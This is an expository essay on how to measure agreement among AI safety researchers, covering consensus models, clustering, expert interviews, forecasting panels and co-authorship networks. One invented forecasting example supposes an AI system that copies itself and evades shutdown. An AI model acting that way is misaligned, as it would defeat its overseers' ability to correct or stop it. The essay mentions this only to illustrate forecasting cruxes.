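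A shared key can also be false. In a test with 41 students and 40 general-knowledge statements, the model recovered 39 of the right answers without being given any. It wrongly marked as true a statement that the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton, because most of the students believed it. Similarly, a strong consensus among AI safety researchers that AI takeover is likely would show that they share the belief, but not that it is correct. "Competence" is also a misleading word for contested questions, because a well-informed dissenter would get a low score.

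The way people fill in questionnaires can also produce a false consensus. Suppose two people have no beliefs in common, but each ticks "agree" for a random 80 per cent of statements. They will match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of them. The corrected rate is 0.36, as if each had a competence of 0.6. Survey designers can reduce this problem by reversing the wording of half the statements. Analysts can also replace simple matches with covariance, which measures whether two people's answers vary together.

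### Sorting respondents into groups

If the answers don't fit a single answer key, an analyst may want to know who agrees with whom, and three techniques are commonly used to find out. Principal component analysis (PCA) combines the questions into a few new scales that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. If people who expect AGI soon also tend to expect a catastrophe, one scale might run from expecting AGI late and safe to expecting it soon and dangerous. With two such scales, the analyst can plot each person as a point on a map.

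K-means then divides the points into *k* groups, a number the analyst chooses. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Latent class analysis instead assumes that each respondent belongs to one of several hidden types, each with its own probability of agreeing with each statement. It estimates these probabilities and the chance that each person belongs to each type, so someone can be 60 per cent likely to belong to one type and 40 per cent to another.

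K-means can mislead because it returns two groups whenever the analyst asks for two, even if the answers don't form separate groups. If researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, k-means would split them at 50 and report one group averaging 25 per cent and another averaging 75, which would look like optimists and pessimists. But people at 49 and 51 per cent, who nearly agree, would be in different groups, while people at 51 and 100 per cent would be in the same one.

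Analysts often check whether groups are real with the silhouette coefficient. Each person's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is their average distance to the other members of their own group and *b* is their average distance to members of the nearest other group. An average score of 0.5 or more is often taken as evidence of real clusters. However, the evenly spread estimates, which contain no clusters, would score about 0.62, so a high average is not enough to show that clusters exist, at least on a single scale.

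A better check is to simulate many sets of answers from one continuous population, with the same averages and correlations as the real survey, and run the same analysis on them. If the groups found in the simulated answers look as distinct as those in the real ones, there is no good evidence of separate camps. Analysts can also split the respondents in half at random and see whether the same groups appear in both halves.

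Researchers often skip even the simplest check, which is to test whether a single group fits the data best. *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, a 2022 review of cluster studies that used behavioural data, found that a third of them never ran this test. Every study in the review concluded that there were at least two groups.

Samples of AI safety researchers may be large enough for clustering, but only if the groups' answers differ widely. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, simulated data with known groups. They recommend 20 to 30 people per expected group, and found that adding people beyond a sufficient number didn't help. K-means had adequate power when the groups' centres were about four standard deviations apart, while methods that let a person belong partly to more than one group needed about three. A survey with 59 respondents, like the Summit's,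 might detect two equally sized camps with sharply opposed views, but would probably miss two camps whose views overlapped.

### Polis and the LessWrong poll on AGI

Polis is an online tool that does this sorting automatically. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Polis fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement, uses PCA to place participants on a two-dimensional map, and groups them with k-means. It tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, according to *K-means*, a page from The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind the tool.

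In late 2022, Niclas Kupper's *LessWrong Poll on AGI* invited LessWrong users to vote in a Polis poll. *Poll Results on AGI* reports that 74 people cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements, and that Polis sorted 70 of the voters into two groups. Broadly, group A thought that AGI would come soon and be very dangerous, and group B thought that it would take longer and be only somewhat dangerous. In group A, 90 per cent thought that a human-level "AI scientist" could improve itself to superhuman levels, compared with 33 per cent in group B. In group A, 79 per cent put the chance of an AI takeover above 15 per cent, while 60 per cent of group B disagreed.

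These are large differences, but they are weak evidence that the voters formed two natural camps. K-means puts people with similar votes together, so the groups were bound to differ on some statements. A third group was also stable for part of the voting, and its members thought, roughly, that AGI would come soon but not be so dangerous. If they still held that view when the poll ended, the final map grouped them with people who disagreed about either timing or danger.

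Polis also couldn't have found that the voters were a single group, because it can report only two to five groups. Gelauff (2026) points this out in *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations. The software also starts each new calculation from the previous one, so the groups it exports can't be reproduced from the votes alone. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis once voting has closed.

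Missing votes were another problem for the LessWrong poll, whose 74 voters cast only about half of the 4,070 votes they could have. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that PCA wasn't designed for agree-or-disagree data, and that some people may be placed in a group whose centre is far from their own views. The Computational Democracy Project accepts that k-means restricts the patterns Polis can find, but values it because the results are relatively predictable and easy to interpret. That is a reasonable choice for a tool meant to help people discuss a topic, but finding out how many camps there are would require a different analysis.

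### Whether the field has two camps

These methods could test a claim made in October 2025 by the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he wrote that people who identify with AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) is inevitable, so it is better for their own company or country to build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. Tegmark added that camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, and camp B binding safety standards.

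Tegmark's evidence was his own experience and two public statements. People from both camps, including the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. He offered it to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

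Signatures are a poor way to group people by belief, because people refuse to sign for different reasons. One commenter on Tegmark's post, who had signed the 2023 statement, liked the first clause of the new one but didn't want public opinion to decide the matter. A commenter from OpenAI thought the text was too vague to make good law and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. Tegmark mentioned someone at a leading company who would have signed but feared the professional consequences.

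Other commenters held views from both camps. One wanted a serious attempt at global coordination, but also investment in safety in case that failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop unilaterally. Another thought that humanity shouldn't race to superintelligence, but that the race would be extremely hard to stop. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, called his framing counterproductive. These responses show that some people fit neither camp, but not how many, because people who feel misdescribed are especially likely to comment.

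To test Tegmark's claim, researchers could ask people from across the field whether superintelligence is inevitable, whether a careful developer should stop if its rivals don't, and whether safety standards should be binding. If he is right, a person's answer to one question should help predict their answers to the others, and most people should be near one of two positions, with few in between. A model with two groups should also fit the data better than a model with one, three or five. If most people are in the middle, the field has a spectrum of opinion, and "camp A" and "camp B" are names for its ends.

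The consensus model can also be used to test each camp separately, since each should have its own shared answer key. In the study of hot and cold remedies, Romney and colleagues separately analysed the 12 people with positive scores, in case the town contained two cultures, but those 12 didn't share a key either. In AI safety, camp B could also lack a shared key if its members agree that nobody should race but disagree about almost everything else.

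Existing surveys don't establish whether AI safety researchers share beliefs, because they included too few questions about slowing AI and because Field's two worldviews are groups of statements rather than groups of people.

### How the choice of questions decides the result

The field looked united after the 2023 statement but divided after the 2025 one. Some opinions may have changed in between, but the main difference is that people who signed the 2023 statement agreed that extinction risk should be a priority, while those who signed the 2025 statement agreed on what to do about it. Someone who wants to build superintelligence carefully and someone who wants to ban it can both sign the 2023 statement.

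The consensus model is just as sensitive to the choice of questions. If two equally large camps have opposite answers on a share *d* of the statements, and everyone has the same competence, the first eigenvalue is (1 − *d*)/*d* times the second, for *d* up to a half. If the camps disagree about 20 of 40 statements, the ratio is 1 and the model shows no consensus. If the survey's designers add 40 statements that nobody disputes, *d* falls to a quarter and the ratio rises to 3. The same people then pass the usual test because they agree about most of the longer list, though they still disagree about the same 20 statements.

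Vague wording makes agreement easier because people can fill in the details themselves. In the LessWrong poll, 64 per cent agreed that technical research needed more focus and 30 per cent passed, so only about 6 per cent disagreed. But the statement didn't say which research, or what should get less attention. Few Summit attendees picked technical safety research when they could choose only three sub-fields. The respondents were different and the surveys were more than three years apart, but the limit on choices probably explains some of the contrast.

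Similarly, 60 per cent of the LessWrong voters agreed that a large enough AI catastrophe "could potentially" lead the US government to take drastic and successful action. Someone who gives this only a 5 per cent chance could still agree with that wording. The groups split sharply on a much more specific statement, that by 2035 it would be possible to train and run AGI with less computing power than Google's 2022 language model PaLM needed. In group B, 71 per cent disagreed, while most of group A agreed or passed.

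Survey designers are sometimes vague on purpose. In the comments on *Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining*, one of CaML's first polls, the organisers explained that they had left "robust alignment" vague so that it could include each respondent's own view of how hard alignment is. The vagueness makes the poll easier to answer, but two people who tick the same box may have different standards for success in mind.

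Vague wording doesn't always produce agreement, as the OpenAI employee's objection to the 2025 statement shows. Tegmark left its terms loose because he thought experts and legislators could work out the details once there was political will for a ban. That may be good campaigning, but it means the signatories could still disagree about what counts as superintelligence, who would enforce a ban, and what evidence of safety would be enough to lift it.

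Survey designers can also make a field look more divided than it is. CaML set out to ask about controversial questions, so its polls can't show how much alignment researchers agree overall. A fairer survey would take statements from the writings of people with opposing views, fix the list before anyone answers, and publish the results for each statement. It could also pair general statements with specific ones. For example, it could ask respondents who agree that governments should prevent a race to superintelligence whether they would support a ban that their own country had to observe even if others did not.

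## Interviews and forecasting panels

As the surveys showed, people who give the same probability of an AI catastrophe may have different catastrophes in mind. An interviewer can ask what they meant by their answer and why they believe it.

Members of forecasting panels also write down why they chose each number, and the organisers can check later whether arguments or events have changed the number.

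### Seventeen AI safety experts

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews were semi-structured, so McLean started from a standard list of questions but could follow up on whatever came up. The questions covered what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how the AI safety community might prevent one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the community had made. McLean asked people to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others.

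On several topics most of those who gave a view leaned the same way, but there was usually someone on the other side.

| Topic | More common view | Opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| First human-level AI | Not radically different from current language models (7) | Quite different (4) |
| Very fast progress once AI can do AI research | Likely (4) | Unlikely (1) |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | Accepted the story to some degree (7) | Rejected it (2) |
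| Regulation of AI development | An important way to prevent disaster (7) | Not enthusiastic (2) |
| Reverse-engineering models' internal workings | Among the most promising research (6) | Negative about it (2) |
| Campaigning for a pause | A mistake (3) | In favour (1) |

The reasons behind these answers also differed. Alex Turner rejected the usual takeover story but thought AI could take over, though only if a person told it to. Nora Belrose gave a takeover about a 1 per cent chance and expected that a military system would be responsible if it happened. She was more worried that AI would make extreme inequality permanent, which she put at about 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on. All three could answer "yes" to a survey question about whether AI might cause an existential catastrophe.

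Three respondents wanted to slow AI down in some way, and three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. These positions are compatible. Turner, for example, would have preferred slower progress but opposed the pause proposals, which he saw as a panicked response to baseless fears.

McLean found more disagreement than expected, but the selection of interviewees made this likely. McLean selected for diverse opinions and backgrounds, as well as seniority and availability, so unusual views were probably overrepresented. Several respondents criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

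Even a random sample of 17 would be too small to estimate proportions precisely. If 7 of the 17 held a view, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its share of the field would run from about 18 to 67 per cent. A view held by one researcher in ten would be missing from such a sample about 17 per cent of the time. Interviews like these are much better for discovering which positions exist than for estimating how many people hold them.

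Interviews can also raise doubts about how independent people's answers are. Four respondents thought that many people in AI safety adopt the views of a few leading figures without thinking enough for themselves. If so, a hundred people who agree in a survey may represent only a handful of independent judgements.

### Interviews that change beliefs

Earlier interviews show that a conversation can change the beliefs it is meant to measure. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to two large conferences. The interviewees were AI researchers in general, and they spoke before ChatGPT came out, so their opinions are now mainly of historical interest.

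Gates presented arguments to interviewees and asked for their reactions. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded to it, at some point in the conversation 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. A questionnaire would have recorded only one of those answers, perhaps whichever came to mind first.

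When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 per cent of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported, and a "lasting effect" could be small. Still, they contrast with Field's experiment, in which short texts about alignment barely changed anyone's answers. People may be more open to an argument when they can raise objections and hear replies.

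An interviewer who makes the same argument to a hundred people will cause some of the agreement that researchers want to measure. A simple precaution is to collect written answers before the conversation starts and report them separately from the answers people give at the end.

Gates also adapted the questions to each person. To avoid frustrating people who had rejected the arguments, Gates was less likely to ask them whether they might work on alignment. Of the 55 people with an answer, 13 were potentially interested, but the share among all 97 was probably lower.

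### The Delphi method

The Delphi method makes changes of mind part of the design. It works in rounds:

1. Each expert answers the questions privately and gives reasons.
2. An organiser summarises the answers and reasons without names, and sends the summary to everyone.
3. The experts answer again, and may keep or change their original answers.
4. The organiser repeats the process until answers stop changing much, or until a fixed number of rounds is over.

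*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI in areas such as health care and manufacturing. Common difficulties are long timetables and experts dropping out. Dropout can create apparent agreement if the experts who leave are those tired of being in the minority.

Anonymity keeps junior experts from deferring to famous ones, but people can still defer to the group. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The organiser reports the median, 20 per cent, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The answers become 12.5, 15, 20, 30 and 50. If everyone does the same in the next round, the answers run from about 16 to 35, a quarter of the original range, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

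Organisers can guard against this by publishing the independent first-round answers alongside the final ones, so readers can see how much the experts agreed before anyone saw the summary. A stronger safeguard is to show a random half of the experts only the arguments, and the other half the arguments and the group's numbers. If only the second half converge, the numbers are probably responsible. It also helps to ask everyone who changes an answer which argument persuaded them.

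### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Participants argued about existential risk for months, but their views hardly converged. Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that the tournament had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. The others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events over short periods, mostly in geopolitics.

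Participants forecast alone at first and later discussed their forecasts in teams. Rewarding accuracy was difficult because forecasts for 2100 could not be scored for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback comes so slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore added other incentives, including bonuses for persuasive explanations. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and the organisers could check those predictions immediately.

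The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group substantially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

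This makes it unlikely that the groups differed only because one had never heard the other's arguments. But it doesn't rule out stubbornness, since people may spend a debate looking for support for what they already think, especially when their forecasts can't be checked for decades.

Short-run results haven't settled the disagreement between superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several sets of forecasts with 18 months of later progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. That is a reason to give superforecasters' long AI timelines less weight, though they could still be right about whether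 AI will kill everyone.

### Looking for the questions that divide people

FRI's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), tried to explain the gap. Of its 22 participants, the "concerned" were all specialists and the "sceptical" were mainly superforecasters. They worked together to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. FRI wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that the answers would come early enough to be useful.

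An invented example shows why good cruxes are hard to find. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 0.1 per cent. They consider whether, by 2030, independent testers will find an AI system that can copy itself and evade shutdown. The concerned forecaster gives this a 40 per cent chance. She would raise her estimate of the risk to 26 per cent if it happened and lower it to 16 per cent if it didn't, which averages 20 (0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16). The sceptic would go up to 0.5 per cent if it happened and stay close to 0.1 if it didn't. The two disagree partly about what the testers will find but mostly about what it would mean for the risk, and they will still be at least 15 points apart whatever the result.

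The real participants had similar trouble agreeing. During the project, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. FRI estimated that one of the best short-term cruxes would close about 5 per cent of the remaining gap, or roughly one percentage point.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So the sceptics generally thought advanced AI could do serious harm. Much of the dispute was about whether the worst could happen within a lifetime, and perhaps about how severe the harm would be.

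By Haas's criteria, this suggests the groups share some causal beliefs about AI's potential for harm but not about how quickly or easily that harm would occur. Their failure to find strong cruxes may also mean they have different standards of validity. Someone who relies on how often past predictions of doom came true will learn little from a new experiment on deceptive models, while someone who relies on arguments about how such models work may consider the same experiment very important. More of the evidence that convinces one of them would not persuade the other.

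A persistent gap between specialists and superforecasters is not evidence that AI safety researchers disagree with one another, because we would also see it if they formed a close epistemic community whose beliefs outsiders didn't share. The concerned group's similar views don't show that such a community exists either, because FRI selected its members for being concerned. To test whether AI safety researchers share beliefs, a study would have to pair them with each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a narrower pilot with FRI to find where experts disagree most about how far AI could speed up AI research (METR, 2025).

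### A panel that meets every month

FRI's largest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), sends the same people a new survey roughly every month and repeats some questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public took part. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-reasoned explanations.

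Experts disagreed widely on some questions. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10 per cent. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51 per cent of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49 per cent to each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar average forecasts, so most of the disagreement was within these professions.

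In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (technology of the century) and agriculture at level 9 (technology of the millennium). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17.

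Nine months of news about AI may have moved panellists' answers, which four months of debate failed to do. Panellists can also see how others have answered, so conformity could have contributed here too. Because this question is about AI's importance, not its danger, the movement may be of little use for understanding the dispute over extinction.

The averages rose only slightly, but some participants changed their answers by more. Although 74 per cent stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15 per cent raised it by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point. Surveying different people each time would have shown only the net shift. Some of these changes may be noise, since people don't answer the same way twice. Asking a few panellists the same question a week apart would show how much their answers vary when little has happened in between.

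### Catastrophe in fast and slow worlds

LEAP's ninth round, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Panellists gave separate forecasts for a future in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and one in which it is rapid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts:

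| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without any assumption about the pace of progress, the experts' figures were 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The Summit attendees' median was much higher, at 25 per cent by 2100, but the Summit question also counted permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone.

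Conditional forecasts help separate disagreement about how dangerous AI would be at a given rate of progress from disagreement about how fast it will progress. Suppose two experts both accept the table's figures for 2100. One gives rapid progress an 80 per cent chance and slow progress 20 per cent, so her overall risk estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 per cent. The other reverses the chances and gets 3.6 per cent. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

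The written explanations also locate the disagreement between optimists and pessimists more precisely than a pair of medians could. Both groups believed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

Panels like this are much less informative about values or policy aims. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An expert could give that answer whether they wanted such a restriction or feared it.

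### Forecasts of what the panel will think

Even carefully written forecasting questions can leave people's beliefs unclear. One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each best matched reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, pointed out that FRI's report at first presented this predicted share of panellists as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

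To adapt titotal's example, suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 20 per cent to say so if it doesn't. She should then predict that 36 per cent of the panel will say it happened (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20), which is well above her own probability. Someone else might answer 50 per cent because he thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or because he thinks the panel will answer at random. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question, and others probably had too.

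FRI corrected the report but defended the format. People in 2030 may still dispute how fast progress has been, so a direct question would be hard to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal recommended asking both questions, the direct one to learn what experts believe and the one about the panel to test their accuracy. The 2026 question about AGI has a similar structure. Experts gave a median probability of 80 per cent that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take years to admit it should give a date later than 2040.

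LEAP also can't yet show whether AI safety researchers agree with one another, because none of its four categories is made up of such researchers. The closest proxy is a broad label covering people with ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good) and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. This group made up 28 per cent of respondents but 14 per cent of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reduced the group's weight to 12 per cent, the overall results barely changed.

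That is reassuring about the panel's averages, but the two groups could still think differently. Cutting a group's weight from 28 to 12 per cent moves the overall mean by 0.16 times the gap between the groups, so a 10-point gap would shift it by only 1.6 points. FRI could learn more by identifying the AI safety researchers on its panel and publishing their forecasts and reasons separately, if there are enough of them.

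## Co-authorship networks

A co-authorship network is a graph that links researchers who have written a paper together. Because it is built from published papers, it can include people who would not agree to answer questions in a survey, interview or panel. If people who work together tend to think alike, the network's shape might show whether AI safety researchers form one community or several.

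### How papers become links

Newman built co-authorship networks for physics, biomedicine and computer science in *Who is the best connected scientist?* A program reads each paper's author list, adds a point for every new name, and links every pair of names on the paper. A paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so five authors produce 10 links and 101 produce 5,050.

Identifying authors by name causes errors in the network. Someone who signs papers in two ways appears as two points, and two people with the same name appear as one. In the biomedical data, "T. Suzuki" seemed to have published 1,697 papers in five years, almost one a day. Merged points are a particular problem when looking for divisions in a field, because they can connect two groups that no real person connects.

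Two people who write a paper by themselves probably know each other better than two of a hundred co-authors do. Newman therefore gives each pair on a paper with *n* authors a weight of 1/(*n* − 1), as if every author divided their time equally among the others. On a five-author paper, each pair gets 1/4. Weights from different papers add up, so two of those people who also wrote a two-author paper together would have a total of 1.25. Some analysts use 1/√(*n* − 1) instead, which gives each pair on the five-author paper 1/2.

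| Authors on the paper | Weight of each pair, 1/(*n* − 1) | Weight of each pair, 1/√(*n* − 1) | Total for each author, 1/(*n* − 1) | Total for each author, 1/√(*n* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Under Newman's rule, every paper adds the same total to an author's links. With the square root, a paper with 101 authors adds ten times as much as a paper with two, so large teams affect the result much more.

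### Measuring the shape of a network

Suppose A, B and C work for companies, and D, E and F work at universities. Each person has written a paper with each of the other two in their own sector, and C has also written one with D. The network has seven links.

All six people belong to one connected component, which means that a chain of co-authors joins any two of them. The chain from A to E runs through C and D. A person's betweenness is the number of shortest chains between other people that pass through them. C's is 6, because C is on the way from both A and B to each of D, E and F. A's is 0. (When two chains are equally short, each counts as half.)

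Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Here it is six out of seven, or 86 per cent. That number is hard to interpret alone, because some links would fall within groups even if people ignored sector entirely. Assortativity corrects for this:

assortativity = (*h* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *h* is the homophily and *e* is the share expected if links ignored the groups. Each sector has half of the link ends in this example, so *e* is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50 per cent and the assortativity is 0.71. A value of 0 means that group membership makes no difference, and 1 means that every link stays within a group.

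Analysts also compare a network with randomised versions of itself, called null models. One kind keeps the links but shuffles people's group labels. Only one of the ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three gives a homophily as high as 86 per cent. Shuffled labels would therefore match the real result one time in ten, which is too often to rule out chance. Another kind keeps each person's number of links but changes whom they link to. This tests whether a result arises only because some people have many collaborators.

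### Safety and ethics researchers at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller used these measures in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to find out whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They filtered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, which left 6,442. They then dropped everyone with only one paper in the filtered set, leaving 4,564 authors. Homophily among these authors was 83.1 per cent, far above what the null models produced, and they concluded that there is a "schism" between the fields.

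The meaning of the 83.1 per cent figure depends on how Roytburg and Miller labelled people. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, from 0 (only ethics keywords) to 1 (only safety keywords). They then combined the scores of each author's papers and called authors "pure" if they ended up at exactly 0 or 1. Of the 4,564 authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 (51 per cent) were mixed. The field doesn't sound deeply divided if half its regular authors have used both vocabularies. Some of the overlap may be superficial, though, because the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in a paper on fairness.

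Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as the share of collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This can't be literally true, because homophily among such authors would have to be 100 per cent. If a safety author and an ethics author wrote a paper together, it would count towards both of their scores, so at least one of them would no longer be exclusively focused on one field.

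Roytburg and Miller probably assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards, although neither the main text nor the appendix explains this. They reported homophily of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. For every 100 links between the sides, this implies about 277 safety–safety links (277/377 = 73.5 per cent) and 214 ethics–ethics links (214/314 = 68.2 per cent). Overall homophily is then 491/591, or 83.1 per cent, which matches the reported figure. The three figures would not fit together like this if links to mixed authors had formed a separate category.

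If a study assigns each author to the field where they have published most, someone with three safety papers and two ethics papers counts as a safety researcher. Her work with safety specialists then adds to the evidence of a schism between the two fields, even though she works in both.

The labels also create some homophily even if authors have no preference for their own side, because they come from the same papers that create the links. Suppose every author has three papers, each assigned to safety or ethics by a coin toss, and is labelled by the majority. If two co-authors share one paper, each has a three-in-four chance of getting the label that matches its topic, so their labels match (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5 per cent of the time. Shuffling the labels among authors would give about 50 per cent, and the difference would look like a preference for one's own side. A better null model would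 shuffle the topics of the papers and then recalculate the authors' labels.

Even so, 83.1 per cent is well above both 62.5 per cent and the roughly 51 per cent we would expect if researchers chose co-authors regardless of side. Safety and ethics researchers probably work mostly with their own side. But Silva's narrower definition would exclude most of these safety papers, so many people on the safety side may not be AI safety researchers.

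### Bridges and short paths

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on very few people. The 1 per cent of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the same 1 per cent were still on 52.9 per cent of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have many co-authors, not because of the division between safety and ethics.

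Other sciences have a similar pattern. Newman found that in physics, an average of 64 per cent of the shortest paths to a scientist ran through just one of that person's collaborators.

The evidence that the network is fragile is weaker still. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of paths that ran through the top 5 per cent fell from 88.1 to 50.8 per cent. It fell by a similar amount with shuffled labels, from 86.4 to 47.5 per cent, and by much more in the rewired networks, from 77.0 to 18.3 per cent. By this measure, the real network was no more fragile than the random ones. Roytburg and Miller wrote in an early version of the abstract that removing a few authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation", but left this out when they published the paper in July 2026.

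They also calculated how many pairs of authors were within a given number of links of each other.

| Maximum number of links | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled. Roytburg and Miller take this shortfall as confirmation of the schism. But ethics researchers were slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers, with only 15.0 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs within five links. At least part of the shortfall therefore seems to come from ethics researchers having fewer or more scattered collaborators, rather than from a barrier between the fields.

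### Two hundred chosen papers

In a 2026 study, social science doctoral students at Columbia University looked at collaboration within AI safety using the hand-picked corpus of 200 papers mentioned earlier, which covers 2015 to 2025. They started with landmark papers, added others they found through forums, social media and searches for prominent researchers, and checked the list against four reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

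Over 95 per cent of the authors were in a single connected component. The students describe the community as densely connected, but large components are normal in science and do not show that researchers share beliefs. Newman found one containing 92.6 per cent of biomedical authors and another containing 85.4 per cent of those in a large physics archive. The students also made a large component more likely by searching for prominent researchers, which brings in several papers by the same people and so links their co-authors. The corpus has at least nine authors per paper on average, so one shared author can connect many people.

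The students weighted the links from a paper with *n* authors by 1/√(*n* − 1). They call this Newman's weighting, but Newman's rule has no square root, so theirs gives large teams more influence. The choice could affect who appears central, but not who is in the component.

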